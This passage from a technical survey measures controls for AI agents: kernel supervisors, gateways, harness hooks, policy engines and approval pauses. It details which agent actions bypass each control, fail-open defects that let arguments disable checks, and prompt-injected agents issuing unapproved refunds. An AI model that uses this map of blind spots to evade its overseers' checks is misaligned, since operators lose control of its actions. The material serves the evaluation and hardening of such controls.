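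This ordering makes the method practical. An average task produced about 28,000 decisions, and only about eight went to the model.

Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of getting an agent to carry them out, for 340 attacks. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded and, in the last column, the percentage of ordinary coding tasks the agent solved when not under attack.

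| Defence | Injected command | Malicious tool | Planted script | Poisoned repository | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 71 |
| AgentSpec: fixed rules for tool calls | 6 | 89 | 0 | 20 | 64 |
| LlamaGuard-Tool: a model classifies each tool call | 0 | 13 | 15 | 18 | 1 |
| Drift: a model compares tool calls with a plan | 34 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| AgentSentinel: ends a program after a harmful event | 16 | 51 | 26 | 42 | 76 |
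| AgentBouncer | 13 | 7 | 15 | 7 | 73 |

Overall, AgentBouncer reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 99.41 to 10.59 percent without lowering the share of tasks solved. It added 47 seconds and less than half a cent to the average task, which otherwise took about a minute.

AgentSpec stopped every planted script, but only because one of its rules blocked all use of Python. That rule also blocked ordinary work, and about a quarter of harmless tool calls failed. AgentSentinel monitors events inside running programs, but 24 attacks did their full damage before it ended the program.

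Most of the 36 attacks that got past AgentBouncer were ambiguous steps, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. Another group of 20 attacks tried to add malicious code to a file that the shell runs at startup. The model's input identified the file but not the content to be written, and 5 of the 20 succeeded. Refusing everything outside the list of 60 would have stopped all 340 attacks, but the agent solved only 8 percent of its tasks under that rule.

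AgentBouncer also reuses its decisions during a task, even though a file, such as an approved script, may have changed since the model judged it. Joos and Pradel note that a changed script would still need approval for any new harmful operation, which limits the damage.

The figures are a better measure of the model's judgement than of resistance to a program that attacks the mechanism. If a supervisor of this kind lets the original system call continue, it is vulnerable to the race that the Linux man-pages warn about. A deployment meant to contain hostile code would have to prevent that race and also block io_uring.

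### What the hook receives and the kernel does not

A check on system calls covers more of an agent's actions than a hook does, but it has less information about each one. Suppose an agent may spend up to $100 per payment and requests a payment of $500. The hook receives the amount, currency and recipient as separate arguments, so one line of code can check the limit. The kernel receives a request to connect to a network address and then encrypted data, so a sandbox that permits connections to the payment service will let the payment through.

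AgentBouncer recovers part of this information by sending all network traffic through a proxy that decrypts web requests and gives the model their addresses and contents. AgentSentinel's model did not receive those details and classified the attacker's connection as safe in 32 of 100 network attacks, compared with 2 for AgentBouncer. The proxy is another component that must be trusted, and it can read the agent's encrypted traffic.

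A hook on a file-writing tool receives the file's new contents before the tool saves them, so the hook could enforce some of the 38 percent of policies that ActPlane leaves out. But if a script writes the file, the hook receives only the command that started the script.

An experiment in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) shows how much a policy check depends on the information it receives. Jing's gate analyses shell commands before they run, identifying the operation, the files involved and their real locations after following any symbolic links. It then returns "allow", "ask" or "deny". It refuses commands it cannot analyse.

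Jing ran 65 short scripts on Linux, of which 57 should have been refused and 8 were harmless. With no check, 25 of the 57 had a forbidden effect. With the gate, none did, and all 8 harmless scripts still ran. Jing then replaced the gate with a profile for AppArmor, a Linux security module, that carried the same policy, and 8 of the 25 forbidden effects still happened.

The kernel check did worse here even though it covered the programs that the scripts started. One reason, according to Jing, is that AppArmor's profile lists what a program may access, and a profile that lets a program write in a folder cannot stop it from destroying that folder's contents. The gate has a separate rule to protect the working folder. AppArmor's limitation comes from its policy language more than from checking in the kernel, since ActPlane, for example, has rules that block deletions in a chosen folder.

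Jing also gave the gate the full text of each script, an advantage that an ordinary hook lacks. Jing writes that any interception based only on the command that starts a script would be "fake". A Claude Code hook for Bash receives the command, so it would have to find and read the script itself. Even then, the script could change before it runs, or it could start a compiled program that the gate cannot read. The gate also cannot carry information from one statement in a script to the next, and it covers only effects on files.

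The numbers are small, and one person wrote the gate, its rules and the test cases. The count of 25 is also slightly too low. Two of the scripts targeted the log of the experiment's results, which they had permission to change. When Jing ran them without the gate, one erased 47 results from the log, but the measurement did not cover that folder, so the script was counted as harmless. The log had the same shared-privilege problem as a hook whose settings the agent can edit.

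Jing also found a fail-open error in the gate. When a command contained a syntax error, the analysis returned an empty list of files. With no files to check, the gate allowed the command. Jing changed the analysis to report the error, so the gate now refuses the command.

ActPlane and AgentBouncer are both designed to combine the kernel's coverage with the information available to a hook, but they get some of that information from the agent they are checking. ActPlane limits the risk by allowing rules from the agent only to add restrictions. In AgentBouncer, the user's task and the agent's stated reason can make the model more likely to allow an operation, and an attacker may have influenced either one. Attacks that put text into the task succeeded 14 percent of the time, twice as often as attacks that did not. Most of those successes were not clearly harmful, but a persuasive explanation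 can still affect the decision, which Uchibeke's fixed rules were meant to prevent.

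## Measuring which agent actions a control checks: the guardscope study

ActPlane's developers measured how well it enforced particular rules. Those results depend on the rules as well as the hooks, and even a perfect rule has no effect on an action that never reaches the control. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) measured only which of an agent's actions a control evaluates, regardless of the quality of its rules.

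guardscope is a measurement framework with two stages. The static stage examines a control's source code and predicts which of 15 action paths the control can check. The empirical stage runs a fixed set of actions on a working deployment and compares the control's log with a separate record made in the operating system's kernel.

### Checked, bypassed or prevented

Each action in a run gets one of three outcomes, unless the evidence is too unclear to decide:

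- *Checked*: the action reached the control, which compared it with a policy and recorded a decision to allow or deny it.
- *Bypassed*: the action took effect and no control evaluated it.
- *Prevented*: something other than the policy blocked the action.

Suppose an agent tries to upload a report to an outside server. If it uses an upload tool and the control allows the call, the action counts as checked, even if the rule that allowed it was a mistake. If a script opens its own connection to the server, the upload bypasses the control. If the network refuses connections to unlisted addresses, the script's upload fails, but the control's log has no record of the attempt.

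In the notation of the first section, a bypassed action took a path in P but not in M. Prevention removes a path from P, as deleting `run_shell` did. A checked action took a path with a check, but that path belongs to M only if the check was also valid, and guardscope only partly tests validity.

### Fifteen paths in five families

Many agents use tool servers, which are separate programs that offer functions such as searching a database. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for the messages between agents and these servers. A server can receive calls over HTTP, the protocol of the web, or the harness can start the server as a program on the same machine and exchange messages through its standard input and output (stdio).

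The 15 paths fall into five families:

- *Tool calls* (four paths): the harness runs a tool inside its own process, or it calls a tool server over HTTP, over stdio or through another local channel.
- *Programs that the agent starts* (three paths): a tool launches a program, a program keeps running in the background, or the agent gives a job to a system service or scheduler that will run it.
- *Actions without a tool call* (four paths): the agent's side performs an operation directly, such as writing a file, connects straight to the network, sends traffic through another program on the machine, or produces output that some other program acts on.
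- *Indirect calls* (two paths): another program wraps the tool call, or the agent delegates work to a second agent.
- *Other protocol messages* (two paths): the agent uses the tool protocol for something other than a tool call, or a tool server makes a request of the agent.

Some of these paths depend on the software's version. Under MCP's newer message rules, for example, servers do not start requests, so a server that needs something from the agent must ask for it in a response to one of the agent's requests. A control that inspects only the agent's requests would miss this path as well as the older one, in which the server starts the exchange.

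### Eight placements

Toyoda and colleagues then considered eight places where a deployment might put its control. One is a baseline with no control. Three use a gateway, a program that inspects requests between the agent and its tool servers. The plain version covers only tool servers reached over HTTP. A stricter version adds forced egress, where the network blocks any outgoing connection its rules do not list. The strictest also routes every local tool server through the gateway.

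Three more placements are in or near the harness. In two of them, the harness applies its own permission system before it runs a tool, either alone or with a gateway behind it. In the third, policy code inside the agent's process checks the arguments just before the call. The last placement is in the kernel.

The table gives the number of paths with each expected outcome, based on analysis of the designs. "Conditional" means that the outcome depends on the deployment's configuration.

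| Placement | Checked | Prevented | Conditional | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Gateway with forced egress | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with forced egress | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Harness permission system | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Harness permission system and gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Policy code in the agent's process | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
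| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Five paths bypass every check placed outside the kernel: direct operations such as file writes, traffic through another local program, jobs given to a service or scheduler, background processes, and requests from a tool server to the agent. They bypass a check in the harness because it runs only when the harness is about to carry out a tool call, and they bypass a gateway's check because it runs only when a request passes through the gateway.

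A control in the kernel misses only tools that run inside the agent's own process, because calling a function there requires no system call. If the function then opens a file, the kernel does receive that request, so the control misses the tool call more than its effect. Jobs given to a scheduler are conditional in the kernel because whether the control checks them depends on which hooks it uses.

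Controls with broad coverage receive less information about the agent's tool call. When the agent reads the file `/data/r.txt` with a tool named `read_file`, the harness's permission system receives the tool's name, the path and the session context. A gateway receives the name, the path and the request headers. Policy code in the process receives only the path. The kernel receives a request to open that path and the identity of the process and its parent, but nothing that identifies the tool or the session. It also receives requests from every unrelated program on the machine.

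Toyoda and colleagues classified existing products by placement and found that gateways were the largest group, although a plain gateway checks the fewest paths of any control. They attribute the prevalence of gateways to cost, since a kernel control has to run on the same machine as the agent. Most classifications are based on documentation and source code, which AI agents analysed and the researchers then checked.

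### How a run works

A control's log cannot show what the control missed, so guardscope needs another record of what happened. It uses Tracee, a sensor that records operations in the kernel with eBPF programs. A run has five steps:

1. guardscope sets up the agent's harness, the control and the tool servers for one placement.
2. It sends a test action that the policy must deny. The run continues only if the control refuses the action and the refusal appears in the log.
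3. It replays 15 fixed actions through the harness. No language model takes part, so every run contains the same actions.
4. It closes the measurement window and collects the control's decisions and the sensor's record.
5. It matches the two and assigns an outcome to each action.

The test in step 2 matters because a control can be running without enforcing anything. Most of the gateway runs used a module of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, the toolkit allows every action if nobody has loaded a policy, and its dashboard can still show the agent as "governed". If a run began in that state, or before the control had finished starting, its results would reflect the faulty set-up instead of the placement.

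For tool calls, the matching in step 5 uses an identifier sent with each request. The control copies this identifier into its log, so guardscope can detect an invented entry. An action that bypasses the control leaves no log entry to match, so guardscope sets the target of each such action in advance and uses it to find the action in the kernel record.

guardscope also checks that denials worked. If the control reports that it denied an action, the kernel record must contain no trace of that action. Microsoft states that its own log records attempts and decisions and does not verify outcomes, so a second record is needed to confirm that a denial held.

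This confirmation depends on the sensor recording every event. *Troubleshooting*, Aqua Security's Tracee guide, warns that the sensor can drop events when its buffer overflows. A dropped event could make a failed denial look successful or hide a bypass. guardscope requires a sensor health report for every run, which would guard against this if the report includes dropped events. With only 15 known actions per run, an overflow is less likely than on a busy production machine.

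### What the runs found

The main experiments used an agent harness named Pi. Seven of the 15 replayed actions were calls to tool servers over HTTP or stdio, and two were direct network connections or messages. The other six wrote files, launched programs or accessed credentials without going through a tool call.

| Placement | Tool calls (7) | Direct network actions (2) | File writes, program launches and credential accesses (6) |
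|---|---|---|---|
| No control | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed |
| Gateway | HTTP checked, stdio bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed |
| Gateway with forced egress | HTTP checked, stdio bypassed | Prevented | Bypassed |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with forced egress | Checked | Prevented | Bypassed |
| Harness, harness and gateway, or code in the process | Checked | Bypassed | Bypassed |
| Kernel (ActPlane) | Bypassed | 1 checked, 1 bypassed | Checked |

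With both the harness's permission system and a gateway in place, the controls evaluated all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without being checked against any policy. An administrator reading the two logs would have found a decision for every tool call but no record of the other eight actions.

The result does not seem specific to one product or machine. A second harness, OpenClaw, gave the same counts as Pi when the researchers tested it with a plain gateway. Two types of processor also gave identical counts for the five placements tested on both.

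The figure of 8 out of 15 does not estimate how often agents bypass their controls, because the researchers chose the actions. A workload with more tool calls would have produced a smaller share. The number of an agent's real actions that resemble the eight depends on the harness and the work. In Claude Code, for instance, permission rules check edits made with a built-in file tool but not writes made by a script.

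The 15 actions in the runs also used only four of the 15 paths in the first table: direct operations, direct network connections, and tool calls over HTTP and over stdio. The expected outcomes for the other 11 paths come from analysis alone. Those 11 include every path with a conditional outcome and four of the five paths that bypass all placements outside the kernel.

Program launches show why the untested entries should be read with care. The expected outcome in the analysis is that a harness checks the programs it launches, but every program launch in the runs bypassed the harness. The two are compatible because the workload launched programs directly, whereas the expected outcome appears to concern launches through a tool. A buyer who read only that a harness "checks subprocess execution" could easily assume that it checks both kinds of launch.

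### Why ActPlane checked fewer paths than its position allows

In the kernel run, ActPlane checked seven actions and missed eight. It allowed six of the seven and denied the other, a program launch, by killing the program as it started. It missed all seven tool calls and one network message.

A control in the kernel should be able to check all four of the exercised paths. ActPlane checked all direct operations, one of the two cases of direct network traffic, and neither kind of tool call. Of the paths its position allows it to check, a control checks only those where its developers have installed hooks. The 13 paths in the first table are therefore an upper limit for a control in the kernel, and the study found no product that reaches it.

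The missed network message used UDP, which lets a program send data without first opening a connection. Toyoda and colleagues attribute the miss to a documented gap in ActPlane's hooks. Zheng and colleagues list a hook on opening a connection but none on sending a message, which would explain the miss. LSM had the same weakness when io_uring added operations before anyone had written hooks for them.

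The run also left out ActPlane's "block" rules, which need LSM hooks, so it provides no evidence about blocking. ActPlane ran in tracepoint mode, in which it can only report an operation or kill the program afterwards, and the one denial was a kill. The researchers chose their Linux version because the software had failed to load on two others.

Another kernel control might score differently from ActPlane. Joos and Pradel report that AgentBouncer, for example, intercepts system calls for files, program launches, networking and process management. The guardscope results for ActPlane therefore don't show whether AgentBouncer would score higher or lower.

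### Does combining controls add coverage?

Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining placements outside the kernel gives a control more information about each action "but not coverage". For example, adding a gateway behind the harness gives the control the headers of each request, but the gateway checks only HTTP tool calls, which the harness already checks.

The conclusion holds for the five paths that bypass all of these placements. Adding more controls outside the kernel does not help if none of them is on the path.

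It does not hold for the other ten. Suppose a deployment combines the harness's permission system with the strictest gateway arrangement, which handles all tool servers and has forced egress. According to the study's table, the combination checks five paths, prevents direct network connections and may check four more, depending on the set-up. Five paths still bypass it, compared with nine for the harness alone and seven for the gateway alone.

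The disagreement is partly about what counts as coverage. Toyoda and colleagues keep prevention separate because it comes from a mechanism outside the policy, and the policy has indeed not evaluated a refused connection. For an owner who wants to stop data from leaving the machine, a closed route is at least as good as a checked one, but forced egress also refuses harmless traffic to unlisted destinations. Even if prevention does not count as coverage, adding the harness to the gateway raises the number of checked paths from three to five.

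The table also seems to understate the combined coverage of the harness and a plain gateway. It lists wrapped tool calls and other protocol messages as conditional for a gateway alone, but as bypassed once the harness's permission system is added. Adding a check in the harness does not stop a request from passing through the gateway, so both should presumably stay conditional.

A control in the kernel and one in the harness complement each other better. In separate runs, the harness checked the seven tool calls and ActPlane checked seven of the other eight actions, so together they would have checked 14 of the 15. In the gateway runs, forced egress prevented the remaining action, the UDP message. These results suggest which layers are worth combining, but nobody has run the three together, and a result of 15 out of 15 would apply only to these actions. Toyoda and colleagues also recommend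 pairing enforcement in the harness with monitoring in the kernel.

### What "checked" does not mean

An action that guardscope counts as checked may still be harmful, because guardscope does not assess whether the control's decision was right. Microsoft gives the example of a policy that lets an agent read a database and post messages to a chat service. The agent could read the customer list and post it in a public channel. The toolkit would check and allow both actions, because it does not evaluate them as a sequence. Guardscope would count both actions as covered.

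A check on launching a program also covers only the launch, not the hundreds of files the program may then open. Anthropic explains that a Claude Code rule for shell commands matches the text of the command, so it may miss even the launch if the program is started in another form, and that the rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

Tool servers raise the same problem. A harness can check each call to a local server, but the server is a separate program, and one call can lead it to take many actions that the harness doesn't check. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox doesn't limit these actions either, because local MCP servers run outside the sandbox with the user's full access.

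The study also did not include actions designed to deceive the control. Its actions were fixed in advance, and each had a known target. Such a run would not reveal a check-use mismatch like the one Watson found by attacking system-call wrappers. guardscope would probably have counted the wrappers' calls as checked, because under an ordinary workload the kernel used the same argument that the wrapper had approved.

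The single denial in the ActPlane run is similarly weak evidence about enforcement, as Toyoda and colleagues acknowledge. They leave tests against adversarial workloads for future work. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) assumes what guardscope measures, that a control is on the action's path, and examines whether controls on different paths reach the same decision.

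## One policy enforced at four points: a test of agreement

In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Animesh Shaw describes a November 2026 test of Oathpost, a control system for AI agents that Shaw also built. Oathpost has four enforcement points, which all consult one policy decision point. Shaw tested whether each rule has the same effect at all four, as an operator who uses several at once will expect.

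### What each point receives

| Enforcement point | Location | What it can pass to the decision point |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | Around each tool function in the agent's own code | All arguments and the tool's definition, but no network destination |
| Gateway | In front of an MCP tool server | The tool's name and arguments, with the caller's identity taken from the gateway's settings |
| Proxy | On the agent's network connection | The destination and the main data fields of the request |
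| Hook | In a coding agent, before each tool call | The tool's name and input, plus a file path or web address for the agent's own file and fetch tools |

Suppose an agent searches company filings with a tool whose `limit` argument sets the number of results, and the policy caps `limit` at 100. The enforcement point has to translate the call into a request that lists the agent's role, the tool, the arguments and any destination. The decision point evaluates every rule and marks each one "pass", "fail" or "not applicable". It saves a record and then returns "allow" or "deny".

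### 1,865 matching comparisons

Oathpost came with 186 hand-written test cases. Shaw generated another 1,360 from inputs that programs often handle differently, such as very large numbers, look-alike characters and unusual spellings of network addresses. The generated cases had no expected answer, so they could reveal only disagreements. Of the 1,546 cases, 1,540 could run through the decision point.

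Shaw replayed them through all four points and checked the results against the wrapper's, comparing the decision, the outcome of every rule and any changes the policy made to the arguments. A recorder captured the exact query each point sent, and a dummy tool logged whether the call ran. The test also checked that the audit log held exactly one matching record for each call.

| Point | Cases compared with the wrapper | Matches | Cases it could not carry | No decision |
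|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 345 | 345 | 1,195 | 0 |
| Proxy | 1,173 | 1,173 | 367 | 0 |
| Hook | 347 | 347 | 1,188 | 5 |

All 1,865 comparisons matched in each of three runs. This is not very surprising, because the four enforcement points share one decision point and should get the same answer whenever they send it the same request. The result provides little evidence about products that use a different policy engine at each point.

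Agreement may also be harder when a language model makes the decision. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) presented the same actions to such models in different forms. On one benchmark, four of five specialised models raised false alarms 21 to 47 percentage points more often when the action appeared as a shell command. General-purpose frontier models were stable.

One person built Oathpost, wrote its tests, chose the faults and analysed the results. The tests were run on a development version on a single laptop. Shaw published the raw results but has not yet released the source code, so other researchers can check the arithmetic but not repeat the experiment.

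### Five cases without a decision

In the five cases where the hook produced no decision, `limit` was a very large integer, such as 10³⁰. The policy forbids any value over 100, and the other three points refused these calls and recorded the refusals. The hook never queried the decision point for these calls.

Before sending a question, the hook's code measures the size of the tool's input by writing it out in a standard format. The library it uses for this accepts an integer n only if

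−(2⁵³ − 1) ≤ n ≤ 2⁵³ − 1,

which is the range in which a common number format can represent every integer exactly. Any other integer causes an error. The hook's code treated every such error as a sign that the input was over its size limit, and assumed that the decision point would refuse the input too. In fact the decision point accepts these integers.

Shaw then tested the hook alone, with a stand-in decision point that denied everything.

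| Value of `limit` | Session | Decision point consulted? | Outcome | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁵³ − 1 | Either kind | Yes | Call refused | Decision recorded |
| 2⁵³ or more | Fail-closed | No | Call refused, with the wrong reason | No decision record |
| 2⁵³ or more | Fail-open | No | No verdict | No decision record, but a counter of gaps rises by one |

The fail-closed session was safe, although it would also refuse a harmless call that contained such a number. In the fail-open session, the call would run despite Oathpost's policy if the coding agent's own permission rules allowed it. The hook also showed the user the words "observe mode lets it run", even when the policy was in enforce mode.

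The default setting made this more serious. Oathpost has one setting for whether a role's policy is enforced or only observed, and another for what happens when no decision is available. The second defaults to fail-open, even for enforced roles. If an administrator turned on enforcement and changed nothing else, the agent's own arguments could switch off the check, much as a visitor's header could in Next.js.

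Claude Code's `onFailure` setting might not have helped, because according to Anthropic a hook that finishes normally and returns nothing counts as successful.

The hand-written cases had no integers this large, and an earlier check of such values had compared only the wrapper and the proxy. This one counterexample shows that a check on the path can fail to apply its policy, even when the policy is correct. But Shaw did not use a real coding agent, so the test did not show a forbidden call taking effect.

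Envoy, a widely used network proxy, had a similar flaw. According to an advisory on GitHub, outside clients could make Envoy send an invalid query to its authorisation service. If Envoy was set to allow requests when that service failed, the client's request went through unchecked. Intruder (2024) lists four releases that fixed the flaw. According to Envoy's *External Authorization*, the proxy fails closed by default, so only sites that had changed the setting were exposed.

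### What to do when no decision arrives

Some developers choose fail-open deliberately. By default, Gatekeeper, which checks changes to Kubernetes clusters, lets changes through without enforcing its rules when its checking service is down. Gatekeeper's *Customizing Admission Behavior* explains that its developers cannot know how reliable the service will be in each cluster, and describes a trade-off between availability and enforcement. *Failing Closed* says that a later audit should find any invalid resources that got in. An audit may be enough for a faulty configuration that someone can remove afterwards, but it does not undo a payment or recover leaked data.

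A companion study, *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026), measured both choices by shutting down parts of Oathpost while a test program made calls through the wrapper. In runs without a fault, every call went ahead.

| Component killed | Fail-closed calls refused | Fail-open calls that ran without waiting for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Database | 199 of 2,183 | 62 of 1,888 |
| Decision point | 60 of 1,857 | 41 of 1,770 |
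| Cache | 105 of 2,123 | 65 of 1,989 |

Every fail-closed call that ran had a recorded "allow". Before running each fail-open call in the last column, the wrapper saved a marker recording that the call had no decision. This marker is more useful than the hook's counter, which records that a call went undecided but not which one.

A fail-open check can also let calls through unchecked when nothing has crashed. Oathpost's decision point handles at most 64 requests at a time and rejects any beyond that, which has the same effect on the caller as an outage. An agent that makes many calls at once could therefore get some of them past the check.

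Failing closed can be dangerous too, for instance if a robot cannot stop because its authorisation service is down. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) proposes refusing ordinary robot actions during an outage but authorising a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping or calling for help. Those actions have their own narrow policy, so the controller does not have to fall back on running whatever the language model requested.

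*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) adds that statistics need a separate category for actions that nobody evaluated. Counting them as compliant overstates a system's reliability, while counting them as violations understates it.

### Cases that a point could not carry

The hook could not express 1,188 of the 1,540 cases, or 77 percent. Shaw calls these cases "not expressible" and never counts them as agreement. A case is not expressible if the enforcement point cannot submit it to the decision point without changing the question.

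Most of the hook's gap came from the test adapters, the code that feeds each case to an enforcement point. The hook can work out a file path or web address only for the coding agent's own file and fetch tools. Its adapter presented every tool as external, so it could not test rules about destinations. Based on a reading of the source code, Shaw attributes 857 of the 1,188 cases to this. The other 331 reflect limits of the hook itself, which cannot, for example, report when a caller's credentials expire.

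The 77 percent figure therefore does not measure how much of a policy the hook can enforce. It still limits the agreement result, because the hook's 347 matches cover less than a quarter of the cases.

Missing information can also weaken a policy in normal use. If a question reaches the decision point without a destination, the rules on network destinations count as "not applicable" and do not block the call, even if the policy lists the only destinations the agent may contact. The wrapper, gateway and hook all behave this way, so a test of agreement does not reveal the problem. An operator who relies on such a list behind a gateway with no destination settings has no control over destinations. Making the role fail-closed would not help, because the decision point still returns a decision.

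Shaw suggests a check before deployment that lists which enforcement points can trigger each rule. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a related tool, an analyser that reports policy settings that refer to data fields it cannot find. The policy in that system can cover only the fields that each connection to a service exposes.

### Lost arguments that leave the answer unchanged

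To find out what the tests could detect, Shaw added ten kinds of fault to the gateway, proxy and hook. One fault removed all the arguments from the question before it reached the decision point. In 120 of the 217 cases this could affect, the answer differed from the wrapper's. In the other 97, the decision and the outcome of every rule stayed the same, so comparing answers did not detect the fault.

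Missing arguments don't change the decision when no current rule depends on them. Suppose the policy has no rule about `limit`, and the gateway drops that argument from every question it sends to the decision point. The decisions are still correct. If the operator later adds the cap of 100, the decision point still doesn't receive `limit`, so a call with a `limit` of 5,000 goes through. This is a check-use mismatch, because the decision point checks the call without the argument and the tool runs with it.

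The tests caught the 97 faults by comparing the query each point sent with the original call. The same method caught all 131 cases in which the proxy lost the destination, whereas comparing answers caught only 46 of them.

Across all ten kinds of fault, the tests caught all 2,660 cases that a fault could affect. But the faults came from the test suite's own list, so this was a fairly easy test. Shaw also made 149 small changes to the source code of the three points, and the tests missed 73 of them. Some of those 73 did not change behaviour, but others exposed real gaps. For example, the hand-written cases did not detect the loss of the field that records whose authority an agent is acting on.

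To catch its own errors, the decision point evaluates each question with two separately written policy engines and returns an error if they disagree about which rules fail. Of the 343 altered versions of the engines and their shared code that loaded, 228 caused a disagreement in at least one case. However, a mistake in the shared code can give both engines the same wrong answer.

### Records that are missing or misleading

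Oathpost links its audit records in a hash chain. Each record includes a short code computed from its own contents and the previous record's code, so changing an old record breaks the links after it. But if the newest records are missing, the remaining chain still passes verification.

Oathpost's decision point guards against this by saving each record to disk before it answers. In the companion study, Shaw tested this with 13 kinds of fault and compared the chain with a separate list of what each client had received. None of the 125,112 decisions that clients received was missing from the chain. Shaw then let the database confirm each record before it was on disk, and crashed the database in five runs. Seven decisions that clients had received were lost, but every chain still passed verification.

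The hook's defect left a different kind of gap from a lost record, because the decision point never made a record of these calls. In a fail-closed session, an administrator reviewing the recorded denials would not find the refused calls.

A record also does not prove that the action ran. In the fault tests, 287 requests got no answer although the chain held a decision for them, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the wrapper's two-second limit. A fail-closed wrapper would have refused those calls by then, even if the decision in the chain was "allow". When the cache failed, 65 fail-open calls had both a decision record and a marker for a missing decision.

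A recorded call that ran may not have run as written. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, examined 47,828 shell calls from coding agents on Windows. Of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text, Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12 percent before they reached the program. When the change affected backslashes, the wrong action ran with no reported error about four times in five. A hook receives the command before these changes, so it can check and record a different command from the one that runs.

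## Approval gates in six agent frameworks, and a gate outside them

A policy engine usually answers within milliseconds, but a person asked to approve an action may take minutes or hours. Many developers build agents with a framework, a library that supplies much of the harness, and most frameworks can pause a run until that person decides. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested what six frameworks do while waiting for the decision.

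Khan starts from four things an operator would expect:

1. *Approval*: while the run is paused, no action that needs approval takes effect before the person decides.
2. *Rejection*: a rejected action never takes effect.
3. *Resumption*: when the run continues, each action takes effect at most once.
4. *Cancellation or timeout*: once the framework reports that a run has stopped, none of its actions takes effect.

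An action takes effect when the tool can no longer take it back, for example when an e-mail is sent. None of the frameworks guarantees all four in a formal specification. Khan inferred them from feature names and documentation. LangChain's *Interrupts*, the guide to LangGraph's approval feature, describes the feature as a way to "pause graph execution at specific points", where the graph is the whole workflow.

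### How a rejection comes too late

Suppose a support agent decides to issue a refund and e-mail the customer that the money is on its way. Neither action needs the other's result, so the framework runs them as parallel branches of one step. The developer has put an approval pause before the refund and expects it to stop the whole run.

| Order of events | Refund branch | E-mail branch |
|---|---|---|
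| The step starts | Reaches the pause and waits | Starts |
| The step ends | Still waiting | Has sent the e-mail |
| The operator receives the request | Still waiting | Finished |
| The operator rejects it | No refund | The customer has an e-mail that is now false |

A faster operator would not help, because the framework passes the request to the operator only after the step has ended. Khan tried pauses from zero to two seconds in LangGraph, and the parallel action took effect in all 20 repetitions of each pause length.

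Khan also generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval pause. All 577 actions on other branches in the same step as the pause ran during it. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps ran during the pause, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after it on its own branch.

That last result limits the problem. LangChain also documents how to put the pause inside a tool, before the tool acts. A developer who does this for every risky tool should avoid this leak in LangGraph, since each action then has its own pause before it. The leak affects operators who expect one pause to stop everything. Khan calls it a mismatch between expected and actual behaviour, and leaves the frameworks' maintainers to say whether it is a bug.

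### Results for the six frameworks

The test programs used no language model. Each tool only added an entry to a log, which showed when and how often its action took effect.

| Framework | Parallel action runs during the pause | Action repeats on resumption | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
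| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | No pause before actions | Not tested | Yes | No, but the report comes late |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The leak occurred in all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action. The tested release of CrewAI, the sixth framework, asked for human feedback only after a tool had run.

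The repeated actions occur because LangGraph resumes by restarting the interrupted part of the workflow from its beginning, so a payment made there before the pause happens twice. LangChain's guide warns that code before the pause runs again. Three other frameworks avoid this by keeping a record of finished work.

Cancelled actions still took effect mostly because the tools ran in separate threads, which the frameworks did not stop. The OpenAI framework has a simple safeguard for timeouts. It rejects a time limit on any tool it could not interrupt.

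Newer releases have not moved the check outside the framework. *Airlock* (2026) lists the stop controls in several frameworks, including later versions of LangGraph and CrewAI. It finds that every control that can stop an action before it runs is inside the framework's process, and that none is at the point where the action takes effect.

### How often models create the conditions

The leak requires parallel actions, so a model often has to request two in the same turn. To measure the whole sequence, Khan gave four models three tasks that had tended to produce such turns in earlier tests. If a model requested a consequential action together with a harmless lookup, the test ran a LangGraph workflow with the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on another.

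| Model | Runs with a leak (of 300) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |
| Total | 215 of 1,200 |

Every run in which a model combined the two requests leaked, which is unsurprising given the workflow's layout. The table therefore mainly measures how often models combine requests on tasks chosen to encourage it.

The models seldom triggered this gap on ordinary tasks. Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. In 71 turns that included a write, such as changing an order, neither model added a lookup to the same turn. Claude always made its writes one at a time, while GPT-4o requested two or more together in 9 of its 52 turns that included a write.

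This depends on how the models behave, since the frameworks do not enforce it. In five tasks that Khan designed around two separate writes, such as releasing software and announcing the release, GPT-4o requested both writes at once in all 500 runs. An attacker can also encourage such combined requests. When a support ticket contained a hidden instruction to issue a refund, GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 of 100 runs, compared with 7 for Claude. Newer versions of these models may behave differently.

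Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures, including five about parallel approval requests. None describes an action that took effect while someone was deciding. Operators might not notice such an action, but there is still no confirmed case outside the tests.

### Decisions that do not control the action

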